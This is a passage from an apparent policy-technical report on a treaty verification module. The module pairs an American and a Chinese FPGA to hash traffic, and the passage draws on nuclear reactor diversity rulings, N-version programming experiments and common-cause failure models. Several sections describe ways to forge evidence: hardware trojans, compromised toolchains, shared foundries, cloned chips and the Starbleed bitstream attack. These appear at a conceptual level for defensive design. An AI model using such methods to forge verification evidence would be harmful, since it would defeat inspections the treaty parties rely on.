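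The chips in a paired module must produce the same hash from the same data, so they can't differ in function or signal. The module therefore depends mainly on differences in the chips and toolchains. The reactor's strongest protection also comes from differences between its chips. The NRC found that if a failure was limited to one FPGA technology, the difference in technology was enough to preserve the safety function, even without counting the protection from the modules' different jobs.

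That condition matters because a mistake in the shared requirements could cause both technologies not to respond to a dangerous pressure. They would then fail together even if the chips worked perfectly. For the same reason, the NRC's finding would not cover a mistake in a treaty module's common source design.

Beyond the NuScale case, the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007) sets out a technical basis for choosing differences that can counter common-cause failures. It draws on nuclear and non-nuclear experience, expert knowledge and best practice, and considers which differences compensate for which kinds of failure. The NRC also cites it in its staff guidance for reviewing digital safety systems. A treaty body could take the same approach by asking which specific failure each difference is supposed to prevent. For example,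 two toolchains can help against a compiler mistake, but not against a false reading from the network.

### Separate teams and separate vendors

The NRC asked NuScale why it did not plan to use separate teams to design or check the two FPGA versions. NuScale cited the Knight and Leveson experiment, in which separate teams wrote versions of the same software and tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. It also cited research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that almost all serious accidents involving software came from errors in the requirements. Separate teams given the same faulty requirements would probably reproduce the fault. The NRC accepted the reply and gave no specific credit for differences between people.

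NuScale also explained why it would check both versions with one simulation tool, different from either vendor's development tools. If the two versions behaved differently, engineers could compare them on the same basis and work out whether the logic or a vendor's tool caused the problem. Using two simulation tools would add another possible source of error.

To find porting mistakes in a paired module, engineers could simulate the source design and both translated versions with the same tool, made by neither FPGA vendor. But a compromised simulator could hide a trojan in both versions. The states could agree on one tool for routine debugging, then each repeat the final checks with a tool of its own.

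It is less certain that a change of vendor would be enough by itself. NuScale's reply quoted a study that the NRC had requested, the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997). The study's committee thought different hardware could be effective if the designers had also demonstrated functional diversity, but it did not think different vendors' equipment was likely to be effective when it performed the same function. The committee added that using such equipment proved neither that failures were independent nor that they were dependent.

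The NuScale FPGA design varies the chip technology as well as the development tools, so it does not settle the question. A treaty pair of two SRAM chips from rival countries would differ less in chip technology. The states could follow NuScale more closely by pairing an SRAM chip from one country with a flash chip from the other, if they could find two that were fast enough.

The reactor's sensors provide some evidence in favour of using different vendors. NuScale measures the water level in the pressurizer, a vessel that controls the reactor's pressure, with two sets of digital sensors from different suppliers. In its 2025 evaluation, the NRC accepted that electronics from different companies would have different designs, so a digital common-cause failure would affect only one set. The argument for a paired module is similar, but the NRC's conclusion depended on the suppliers having different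 designs. Chips from two companies would make a much weaker pair if they were based on the same licensed circuit.

The flow sensors show the limits of the requirement. All four channels can suffer the same digital failure, which could make them miss low coolant flow. According to the NRC's evaluation, the plant does not rely on this measurement to detect or deal with the accidents it must withstand. A treaty body could likewise save money by using dissimilar chips only where a false result would matter, which would include the hashing path but probably not a temperature display.

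### What the approval does and does not establish

The NRC approved the platform on conditions that each plant must meet, including justifying how it divides safety functions between the two technologies, confirming that its equipment has the promised differences, and giving each technology a unique identification. The identification prevents a technician from mistakenly replacing a flash module in one group with an SRAM module, which would leave three of the four groups with the same technology. The reactor would then appear to work normally until an SRAM flaw left only one group able to signal a trip.

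A paired module would need similar checks after every repair. Inspectors should confirm that it still contains one American and one Chinese chip, and that each is the approved model. If a repair left the module with two chips from one vendor, their hashes would still match, so the comparator would not reveal the mistake.

According to Electronics360's *NRC Approves Safety Platform for NuScale SMR* (2017), the NRC found the platform acceptable for safety systems in nuclear plants. Nuclear Engineering International's *NuScale awards HIPS design contract* reports that NuScale later hired Paragon to complete the platform's final design. The approval is therefore good evidence that a regulator will accept an argument based on two FPGA technologies, but it does not show how often the two fail together in operation.

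### Seals and cameras in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are closer to the treaty problem because the inspected state may be trying to cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its basic method is accounting, in which inspectors check the declared amounts against their own measurements. Nuclear Engineering International explains that containment and surveillance provide additional evidence. A seal can show whether somebody has opened a container since the last inspection, and a camera can record movements around it.

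Safeguards inspectors can cover the same container or route with two devices, an arrangement called dual containment and surveillance. The devices need to be hard to defeat by the same method. If a container has two identical seals, a state that learns to open that type without leaving a trace can open both. A seal and a camera are a better pair, because forging the seal does not erase the pictures. They may still share a weakness if, for instance, both store their records in the same computer.

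The seal and the camera differ more than two FPGAs do, since they measure different things. The seal registers an opening, and the camera shows who approached and when, so each can reveal an event the other missed. A second FPGA hashing the same traffic adds less information, but comparing the two results takes no judgement, whereas an inspector has to decide whether a blurred figure on camera was doing anything suspicious.

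The two arrangements also differ when a device fails. If a camera fails but the seal is intact, inspectors still have some evidence that nobody opened the container. But if one FPGA fails, the state that trusted it has no reason to accept the other FPGA's hashes, so the spare has to be a complete pair.

A treaty could combine cameras with a paired module. The cameras that guard the module's enclosures could also show someone running a cable around the splitter, which two matching hashes would not reveal. The cameras and the module would need separate records and signing keys, or an attacker who got into one computer could change all the evidence.

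### Guarding against accidents and opponents

The title of the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) refers to common-cause failures due to "latent design defects", which are mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. These mistakes cause failures by accident, and reactor operators normally want to find them. But a state that wants to cheat on a treaty can study the published design, look for the parts that both chips share, and wait until a false result would be most useful.

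During maintenance, a reactor's protection depends partly on the operator's honesty. NuScale's technicians can take a safety module out of service and set its vote to "trip" or "bypass". A bypassed group cannot vote for a trip, but a trip still requires two votes from the other groups. If technicians bypassed group B while the chips in groups A and C had a common fault, only group D could vote for an automatic trip, and its one vote would not be enough. Reactor operators have a strong reason to avoid this and repair the equipment quickly. In a treaty module, the operator is the Prover, who might welcome a bypass. The module therefore should not have a switch that lets traffic continue without evidence, unless both states control it.

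An attacker can also get around differences that protect well against accidental flaws. The same accidental flaw is unlikely to appear in a flash chip and an SRAM chip, because they work differently. But an attacker could put a different trojan in each chip and design both to forge the same hash. The different technologies would make this more work, but a company that made both chips could do it alone.

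Separate vendors may offer only modest protection against accidents, because people in rival countries may make similar engineering mistakes. But they are much less likely to cooperate in forging evidence for one of their governments. The difference in vendors, whose value the National Research Council's committee doubted, is therefore the main reason to use an American and a Chinese chip. Using different FPGA technologies as well would better protect the module against honest mistakes, but it would still need two vendors that are not both controlled by the same state.

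## Estimating the chance that both chips fail together

Suppose each chip has a 1% chance of being bad, meaning that it will give a false hash when it matters. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. If the chips fail independently, the chance that both are bad would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so the second chip would make the module a hundred times safer. In general, a chance of p for one chip would become p² for two.

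Multiplying the two chips' chances of failure is correct only if they fail independently, meaning that learning one is bad doesn't change the chance that the other is. Failures caused by radiation are close to independent. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 10,000 modules have a total of 17.5 upsets a year that change a chip's output, and each lasts about 50 milliseconds. The chance that the partner chip is already faulty when an upset occurs is about 1.4 in a trillion, so across all 10,000 modules, two upsets would overlap in the same module about once in 40 billion years. Even then, the two wrong hashes would almost certainly differ, and the comparator would block both.

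Design mistakes don't behave like this, because people working separately often get the same things wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The best-known test of independence is the 1986 experiment that NuScale cited to its regulator. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

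Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Each program produced 241 results per input, and any difference from a well-tested reference program counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

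The published counts also show how an average pair of these programs would perform, which is the closest equivalent to a two-chip module.

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Both programs in a pair, if independent | 0.36 |
| Both programs in a pair, as observed | 13 |

A second program therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 54. Independence would have given a factor of about 1,900.

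One program from the University of Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two programs from the University of California, Irvine, also failed on all 71. Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared mistakes to gaps in the students' mathematics. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

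Even if two national teams each write their own hashing design, both could mishandle the same unusual case of a damaged frame coinciding with a block boundary.

### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a six-page specification left little room for the programs to differ. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

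In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than UCLA's in every case where UCLA had published failure rates. They also said that counting identical faults was the wrong test. Many faults in their own programs looked unrelated but still caused failures on the same inputs, so researchers have to check whether the failures coincide, which the UCLA group had not reported doing.

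Later evidence supports Knight and Leveson. According to their reply, a NASA-led group that included Kelly tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. The group's report is *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

One of Joseph's objections is stronger for a treaty module than it was for the original experiment. He argued that a system of several programs gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed. Their reply holds for a missile interceptor, but a paired module is supposed to release nothing when its chips disagree. The 13 joint failures per million are therefore an upper limit on the false results a comparator would have let through.

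Knight and Leveson objected to reliability figures calculated on the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. They never claimed that multiple versions were useless. Groups of three programs that took a majority vote failed on average 0.004% of the time, compared with 0.07% for a single program.

Cost used to be the other big obstacle, because each new version meant paying another team. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. Two states could now afford to compare many versions of the hashing design, but versions from one language model might well repeat the same mistakes.

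### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee explained the problem mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They considered all the versions that programmers might write for a job and let θ (theta) be the share that would fail on a particular input. θ is near 0 for an easy input and higher for a difficult one.

If two teams work separately, the chance that both versions fail on a given input is θ × θ. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

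P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term, (E[θ])², is the chance that both chips would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so the true chance can't be lower than that. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

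Suppose every version of a hashing module handles 99% of blocks correctly, but the other 1% contain odd frames on which one version in ten fails. Since all the failures fall on the odd blocks, two versions fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one block in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate of one in a million that comes from squaring a single version's failure rate of 0.1%. If the first version has failed, the block must be an odd one, so the chance that the second fails too is 10%.

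Adding more versions also helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote among five versions would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000 if they failed independently, but because some inputs are harder than others, it cuts the rate by a factor of only about 100. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions instead of five.

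### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions came from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input can then be difficult for method A and easy for method B:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

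The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. It is negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Suppose half of the odd blocks contain very short frames and the other half contain damaged frames. Every version in the table still fails on 0.1% of all blocks.

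| Methods | Failure rates on short frames | Failure rates on damaged frames | Joint failures per million blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method twice | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% | 100 |
| A and B nearly opposite | 19% and 1% | 1% and 19% | 19 |
| A and B completely opposite | 20% and 0% | 0% and 20% | 0 |
| Independent failures | – | – | 1 |

If the two methods have completely opposite weaknesses, they never fail together, and the covariance is slightly negative (−0.000001). But if each fails on 1% of the blocks that are difficult for the other, the covariance is positive again, and joint failure is 19 times as likely as it would be if the methods failed independently. This is because nearly all blocks are easy for both methods, so the few odd ones are harder than average for both, even though each method is much better at one kind.

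The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) found no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller had calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in another experiment, but the review calls that case "rather a contrived one".

The extension still gives the states a good reason to use different methods, because two equally reliable methods should on average produce fewer joint failures than one method used twice. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies the same mathematics to hardware. Parts from two manufacturers may have different weak points even if their designs are the same, because each manufacturer's testing removes different defects.

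Different methods do not protect against mistakes in a source design that both chips share, so the joint failure rate for those mistakes is p, not p². Boeing accepted a similar weakness in the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it used different processors but decided against different software, because keeping the software teams apart would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers, which help to catch mistakes in the requirements. This account makes it more likely that the 777's three makes of processor ran one source program, as the engineer in the 1996 discussion remembered.

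### The beta factor

Safety engineers often use a simpler formula that doesn't require knowing how difficult each input is. They divide a part's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause that affects both parts. The beta factor, β, is the share with a common cause. If each part fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers common causes of failure, which adding a second chip does not prevent. The second term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and only their probabilities are multiplied. With illustrative values of p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. This is about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the chips failed independently.

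Littlewood cites data on redundant hardware that put β between 0.07 and 0.4. The table applies these values to the illustrative 1% failure rate.

| β | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | Same |
| 0.07 | 0.079% | 8 times as high |
| 0.1 | 0.108% | 11 times as high |
| 0.4 | 0.404% | 40 times as high |

The common causes limit how much the second chip can reduce the risk. If β is 0.1, the reduction is at most tenfold, however small p is.

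Littlewood also doubts that β stays the same as parts improve. Suppose engineers reduce each chip's separate failures from 0.9% to 0.09% but don't find any of the common causes, so failures from those stay at 0.1%. Each chip now fails about a fifth as often, but the chance that both fail together only falls from 0.108% to 0.100%. β has risen from 0.1 to 0.53, so anyone who kept using the old value would greatly overestimate the improvement.

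None of these sources gives a β for an American and a Chinese FPGA, and it would be a mistake to borrow one from pumps or valves. The states could instead measure accidental joint failures directly. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A hashing module is easier to test because it repeats the same small job so often. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 trials without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which a pair computing 417,000 hashes a second could complete in about three hours.

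The engineers would have to check the hashes against a trusted reference, since two matching hashes could both be wrong. The test traffic would also have to contain unusual frames as often as real traffic does. Even a perfect result would apply only to accidental failures, not to failures caused by trojans.

### What changes with an opponent

Accidental faults don't favor either chip, but a rival state can compromise one of them much more easily than the other. The United States should assume that China controls the Chinese chip, since China could order its maker to cooperate. Under that assumption, the chance that this chip will produce false results for China is 1. If *a* is the chance that China has also compromised the American chip, then the chance that China can forge evidence is 1 × *a* = *a*.

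China should reason the same way about the American chip. If *c* is the chance that the United States has compromised the Chinese chip, *c* is also the chance that the United States can forge evidence. The table uses illustrative values of 1% for *a* and 2% for *c*.

| Module | Chance that China can forge evidence | Chance that the United States can forge evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American chip only | 1% | 100% |
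| Chinese chip only | 100% | 2% |
| Both chips | 1% | 2% |

The pair protects the United States against forgery as well as an American chip alone would, and China as well as a Chinese chip alone would, so it does not square the odds of forgery for either state. The benefit is that one device protects both. With a single chip, one state would have to accept evidence that it believes the other can forge.

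This affects where each state should spend its money. Making the Chinese chip more secure protects China but doesn't reduce the risk to the United States, which already assumes that chip is compromised. To reduce its risk from 1% to 0.5%, the United States has to make the American chip more secure.

Squaring the chance that one chip fails is reasonable for accidents with separate causes. It is also a reasonable starting point for attackers with no special influence over either vendor, such as a criminal group that would have to break into both companies from outside.

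### Testing the argument on three attacks

Suppose first that China penetrates the American vendor. China then controls both chips and can forge evidence without causing a mismatch. It is still protected against American forgery, because the United States cannot compromise the Chinese chip.

The probability of this attack, *a*, has to include every way of falsifying the American chip's output, such as tampering with the design, the factory or the toolchain, swapping the chip on its way to the data centre, or stealing its signing key. If there were five separate routes with an illustrative risk of 0.2% each, *a* would be about 1%. Unlike an accident rate, *a* also depends on China's choices. China would try harder if a successful forgery could hide a major violation, and it would choose whichever route the United States had guarded least.

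A third state that wants to control both chips has to penetrate both vendors. A spy agency that can break into one chip company is probably good enough to break into another, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies here too, with the attacker's skill in place of the input's difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that only one third state in 20 has a capable enough agency, and that this agency has a 20% chance at each vendor. The average chance of penetrating one vendor is then 1%, and squaring it would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of penetrating both. The correct figure is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 500, which is 20 times as high.

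A third state could also sell or give its access to one of the two rivals. If it had penetrated only the American vendor, China could supply the Chinese chip's half of the forgery. The United States should therefore count this risk as part of *a*, without squaring it.

If the two vendors collude, the chips' separate probabilities of compromise can't simply be multiplied, because a single agreement compromises both. The beta factor (β) for this cause is therefore 1. An illustrative 1 in 1,000 chance of collusion would be ten times the 1 in 10,000 that squaring gives for two separate compromises. A state whose own vendor secretly colluded would lose its protection, just as it would if its rival had broken into the company.

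The two governments could also collude, for example by agreeing to exceed a limit that other countries still observe. Other countries relying on the module would then receive false evidence with two valid signatures. Countries that feared this could ask for a third chip from a supplier they trusted, under the unanimous rule described earlier.

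## What the two chips still have in common

An attacker could compromise both chips with one change to something they share, without breaking into both companies. The American and Chinese FPGAs run the same source design and sit on the same circuit board, and their vendors may use some of the same tools, factories and licensed circuits. A flaw in any of these could make both chips produce the same false hash, which the comparator would release.

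### One source design

Suppose the engineers who write the source design expect frames of up to 1,500 bytes, so they store each frame's length in an 11-bit counter, which counts up to 2,047. Some networks use "jumbo" frames of 9,000 bytes. The counter returns to zero every 2,048 bytes, so it would record a jumbo frame as 808 bytes long. If the circuit then hashed only 808 bytes, the Prover could change the other 8,192 in its stored records without changing the hash. Switching to jumbo frames would leave 91% of each frame out of the hash, and the two chips would still agree because they share the same source design.

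Experts make mistakes like this. In 2022 the cryptographer Nicky Mouha found one in the reference software for SHA-3, written by the team that designed the hash function. The software mishandled some inputs of around four gigabytes or more because a number became too large for the variable that held it. The flaw dated from 2011, and the programming languages Python and PHP had both adopted the code. A treaty module's blocks are far too small to trigger this flaw, but so are the usual SHA-3 test examples, which helps explain why the flaw lasted so long.

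The simplest remedy is for engineers from both states to review the source design line by line. They could still miss the counter, because 2,047 looks like plenty of room for a 1,500-byte frame. If they did find it, they couldn't tell from the code whether someone had put it there on purpose.

A formal proof is stronger because it shows mathematically that a circuit meets its specification for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. It would expose the counter if the specification required the circuit to hash jumbo frames in full. But if the specification covered only frames of up to 1,500 bytes, the proof would succeed and the flaw would remain. The step-by-step comparisons Brotz recommends have the same limit, because they start from the agreed requirements and work only if those are specific and complete.

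The states could also each write their own source design. Two correct designs will still produce identical hashes for the same message, because the SHA3-256 standard fixes all 256 bits of the output. But the teams would have to agree on what counts as the message, since one design might hash a jumbo frame in full while the other discards it as invalid. If the designs disagreed about only one frame in a billion, a link carrying 62.5 million frames a second would produce a mismatch every 16 seconds on average.

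The engineers would therefore have to run both designs on a lot of recorded traffic before installation. Each disagreement would reveal a mistake or a gap in the requirements, and the first jumbo frame would expose the faulty counter. But if both teams made the same mistake, as many of Knight and Leveson's programmers did, the two outputs would match and the test would miss it.

The states could share one SHA3-256 circuit and prove it correct, then write only the frame-handling logic twice, since mistakes are more likely there.

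### The tools that write the bitstreams

A perfect source design can still become a bad bitstream. Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (2021), in *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, describe commercial toolchains as nearly black boxes, typically tens of gigabytes. An employee of the vendor could make the toolchain insert a trojan, or an accidental bug could expose an encryption key. Malware on the designer's computer could replace part of the toolchain, and someone could alter the bitstream after the toolchain produced it.

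Malware is a particular danger to a paired module if the engineers produce both bitstreams on one computer. A better arrangement is for each state to produce both bitstreams on its own computers and compare its files with the other state's, bit by bit. The states would have to use the same software versions and settings, including the starting values for any random choices the toolchain makes when placing the circuit on the chip. The comparison would expose malware on one state's computers, but not a trojan that the vendor had built into the toolchain, because both states would then get the same bad file.

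Ordinary bugs in synthesis tools are common enough to matter. In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested AMD's Vivado, Altera's Quartus and the open-source Yosys, which all turn source designs into netlists. Their program generates variants of existing circuit descriptions and looks for discrepancies in the tools' output. In five months they reported 15 bugs, and the vendors confirmed nine as new.

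Researchers have also shown that deliberate attacks are possible. Cahill and colleagues cite two experiments that exploited the normal behaviour of FPGA tools to insert a trojan's trigger while the tools processed the design, leaving no sign of the change in the source design. In another experiment, researchers found the encryption circuit inside a finished bitstream and altered it to make the key easier to steal. These were demonstrations, and Cahill and colleagues say there is little evidence of hardware trojans in systems in use.

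Two vendors' toolchains can also contain the same third-party software. For example, the American company Lattice's toolchain for small FPGAs lets users choose between Lattice's own synthesis tool and Synopsys's Synplify. If a Chinese vendor had also licensed Synplify, an attacker inside Synopsys might be able to alter both bitstreams. The technology site BestHub lists Chinese toolchains such as Pango Design Suite and TangDynasty, but these could still share code with American ones despite their separate names. The states should ask each vendor for a list of the components in its toolchain.

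The states could create the same problem themselves by using Yosys for both chips. Yosys is attractive because anyone can read its code, but a hidden change to it would then affect both bitstreams.

### Checking a bitstream against the source design

Equivalence checking lets the states look for changes without trusting the toolchain that made the bitstream. A separate tool converts the bitstream back into a netlist, and a checking program tries to prove that this netlist behaves the same as the original design. The program usually matches the inputs, outputs and registers (the small memories that hold values between clock pulses) in the two versions, then compares the logic that connects these points.

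Matching a bitstream to the original design is hard because toolchains rearrange circuits to save space or increase speed. Cahill and colleagues made a simple 32-bit counter that blinked a light. The toolchain removed one unnecessary register, and although the circuit still worked, the checking program could no longer match it to the original. Converting a bitstream back into a netlist also loses the names of internal signals and the boundaries between circuit blocks, so the program has to compare the whole design at once.

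In their first trial on complete bitstreams, only 12% matched their source designs. Cahill and colleagues then made three changes:

1. They used Yosys to turn the source design into an optimised netlist before giving it to Lattice's toolchain, and compared the bitstream with that netlist.
2. They switched to Synplify within Lattice's toolchain, because it seemed less likely to rearrange the finished netlist.
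3. They used a checking program designed for FPGAs, which could recognise more kinds of harmless rearrangement.

All 17 of their test circuits then matched. Next they tampered with each circuit 20 times by changing look-up tables, swapping wires or connecting an internal signal to an extra output. The check caught every change that affected what the circuit did.

The extra output is especially relevant to a paired module because the comparator can't catch a trojan that only leaks data. Equivalence checking can find such a trojan before the module is installed, if the trojan is in the bitstream rather than the silicon.

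Brotz suggests judging such checks by how often they accept a faithful copy and how often they reject an altered one. On the small test circuits, the improved method scored 100% on both measures, excluding changes that did not affect function. Brotz also recommends blind tests, in which one organisation builds the equipment and another tests it. American and Chinese laboratories could take turns hiding changes in bitstreams for each other to find.

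A treaty module would be a much harder test. The largest circuit in the experiment used about 4,000 look-up tables, and no circuit used more than 924 registers. One fast SHA3-256 circuit needs at least 1,600 registers for its internal state, and a module on a 100-gigabit link needs four such circuits plus the logic that reads the frames.

Checks on unaltered circuits took between 3 seconds and about 5 minutes. Checks on altered circuits averaged up to 5 hours, depending on the circuit, and a few had not finished after more than a week. The treaty should therefore require a positive match before anyone loads a bitstream, and treat an unfinished check as a failure. The method increased the number of look-up tables by 15 to 17%, but a module has enough spare logic for that.

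The check compares the bitstream with a netlist from Yosys, so it would miss a trojan in Yosys. Each state could produce a netlist with its own synthesis tool and check the bitstream against both. Each state could also write its own tool for converting bitstreams back into netlists. An attacker would then have to make matching changes to tools from both states. Cahill and colleagues know of a few research groups that have already written such conversion tools for their own use.

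Logical equivalence does not guarantee that a circuit runs fast enough. A malicious toolchain could make some wires so long that signals sometimes arrive late, and the netlist would still look correct. Cahill and colleagues tested another method that would catch this by comparing the circuit's placement and wiring with an approved layout. The method increased the area used by 4.7% on average, but it relied on the vendor's toolchain to report its own output accurately.

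The states can check only chips whose bitstream formats they can read, and the tools described here are all for American chips. The experiment used Project Icestorm, an open-source tool for Lattice's iCE40 family, whose chips are far too small for a 100-gigabit link. By the time Cahill and colleagues published, another open-source tool could convert bitstreams for some chips from Xilinx, which AMD later bought. The security firm IOActive (2024) also cites Project X-Ray, which works on the format of Xilinx's 7-series chips.

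The module needs an equally good tool for the Chinese chip. If none exists for the exact model, the quickest solution would be for the vendor to give both states a full description of the format. The states would still need to test the description, because a dishonest vendor could leave out the bits that activate a trojan.

### Factories and licensed circuits

An FPGA is considered American mainly because an American company designed it. *Silicon Twist*, a paper from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, examined 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and identified orders for 97 AI chips, including FPGAs. American companies had designed nearly all of them, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea made the high-end ones. If a Chinese vendor used the same factory as the American vendor, someone in that factory could alter both chips.

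If both chips were made at the same foundry, the American and Chinese governments might be equally unable to see what happened there. The easiest targets for sabotage would be the output pins and the configuration circuitry, as they would be for a vendor. The two vendors could also share a packaging house, which puts the finished silicon into its case and could swap in different silicon.

Kidd, Lee and Schneier (2025), in *Securing a Silicon Pathway*, find that FPGA production depends on a small number of suppliers and places. They say American companies tend to put cost first and invest far too little in security. A treaty body should therefore not assume that vendors have already checked for shared suppliers. It could ask each vendor to name its factory, packaging house and main subcontractors, and reject any pair of chips that have any of these in common.

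The answers may change over time. Kidd and colleagues note that individual FPGAs often remain in production for more than 20 years, so a vendor could change factories several times during a treaty. The simplest protection is to buy enough chips from one approved batch to last for years.

Chip designers also license ready-made circuits from other companies, so a single flaw can appear in competitors' products. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness that lets a program steal data by exploiting the way processors guess which instructions will come next. The affected processors included the Cortex-A9, designed by the British company Arm. Xilinx and Altera, rivals and the two biggest FPGA companies, had both licensed it for some of their FPGAs.

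A treaty module can avoid that flaw by using FPGAs without built-in processors, since hashing doesn't need one. It still needs transceivers and memory, which vendors may also license. If both vendors licensed the same transceiver circuit, a hidden flaw in it could corrupt the same traffic on both chips before it is hashed.

Both vendors may also have designed their chips with the same software. Synopsys and Cadence supply much of the world's chip-design software, and a compromised version could alter a chip's layout before the layout reached the factory. Changing suppliers would be slow and expensive, so the states would have to rely on sample teardowns, in which they compare the finished chip with the vendor's layout. If the software had already altered that layout, the chip would still match it, so the vendor would also have to check the layout against the original chip design, using a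 different company's software.

### Chinese chips built to replace American ones

Some Chinese FPGAs are meant to replace American ones. GOWIN's *FPGA Supply Continuity and Migration Solutions* advertises Chinese chips that are pin-compatible with models from Altera, AMD and Lattice. Pin-compatible chips have their electrical connections in the same places, so a manufacturer can keep its existing circuit board. EEJournal's *GOWIN's Golly Gosh Low-Cost High-Performance FPGAs* explains that GOWIN started with its own pin layouts, then added compatible ones because customers wanted substitutes for American parts that were hard to find or going out of production.

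Matching pins do little harm to a paired module, because two chips can have the same connections and completely different circuits inside. GOWIN warns customers to check the electrical behaviour, timing and performance before using one of its chips as a replacement.

A copied internal design would be much worse. *Fudan Micro JFM7K325T is a clone of AMD Embedded Kintex 7 325T*, an article on the electronics news site CNX Software, describes a 16-transceiver chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. The article cites a CSET table that labels the chip a clone of the Kintex-7, part of Xilinx's 7-series, but does not say how much Fudan copied. Some readers suspected the chip was a relabelled or refurbished American part. Another reader disagreed, saying its bitstreams were not fully compatible with the original, but gave no test results.

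These possibilities would have very different consequences for a treaty:

| What the Chinese chip shares with the American one | Effect on a paired module |
|---|---|
| Pin layout only | Almost none |
| Circuit design | Both chips may contain the same flaws |
| Circuit design and bitstream format | One toolchain, and any trojan in it, could serve both chips |
| The silicon itself, under a new label | The module has two American chips |

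If the Chinese chip were copied from the American one, both states would be less protected. China relies on the Chinese chip to prevent American forgery, but a copy might contain a weakness that the American vendor had planted or secretly knew about. The United States relies on the American chip, and a Chinese company that had copied it would probably have studied its circuits closely enough to find unpublished flaws.

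A quick test for copying is to load the American chip's bitstream onto the Chinese one. If the bitstream works, the states should reject the pair. If it fails, they still can't be sure the chips are different, because changing an identification number or the order of some bits would make it fail. Inspectors would also have to open several chips of each kind and compare their circuits under a microscope. This is easier than searching for a trojan, because large copied areas would look alike.

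American export controls may have mixed effects on the pair's independence. Li reports in *From FPGA to AI* that the US Commerce Department has put Fudan on its Entity List under a strict designation that limits its access to controlled technology. This could push Fudan towards factories and design software that American vendors don't use, which would make the pair more independent. But CNX Software expects more clones as restrictions increase, because Chinese customers will still need substitutes for American parts.

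### Published flaws in FPGA security

Many FPGAs accept encrypted bitstreams, which are supposed to stop outsiders from reading or changing the design. In *The Unpatchable Silicon*, Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) broke this protection on Xilinx's 7-series chips. Their attack, Starbleed, let someone with access to the chip's configuration connections make the chip reveal its decrypted bitstream or accept an altered one as genuine. The flaw is in the silicon, so Xilinx could not repair chips it had already sold.

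In a treaty module, the main danger from this flaw would be that someone could load an altered bitstream. Reading the bitstream would matter little, because both states would already know the design. If both chips had the flaw, an intruder who reached the circuit board could give them matching trojans. The module would therefore need protection beyond the vendor's encryption. Sandia's verification circuit, described earlier, could show that the approved bitstream was still running, and the enclosures would make the chips harder to reach.

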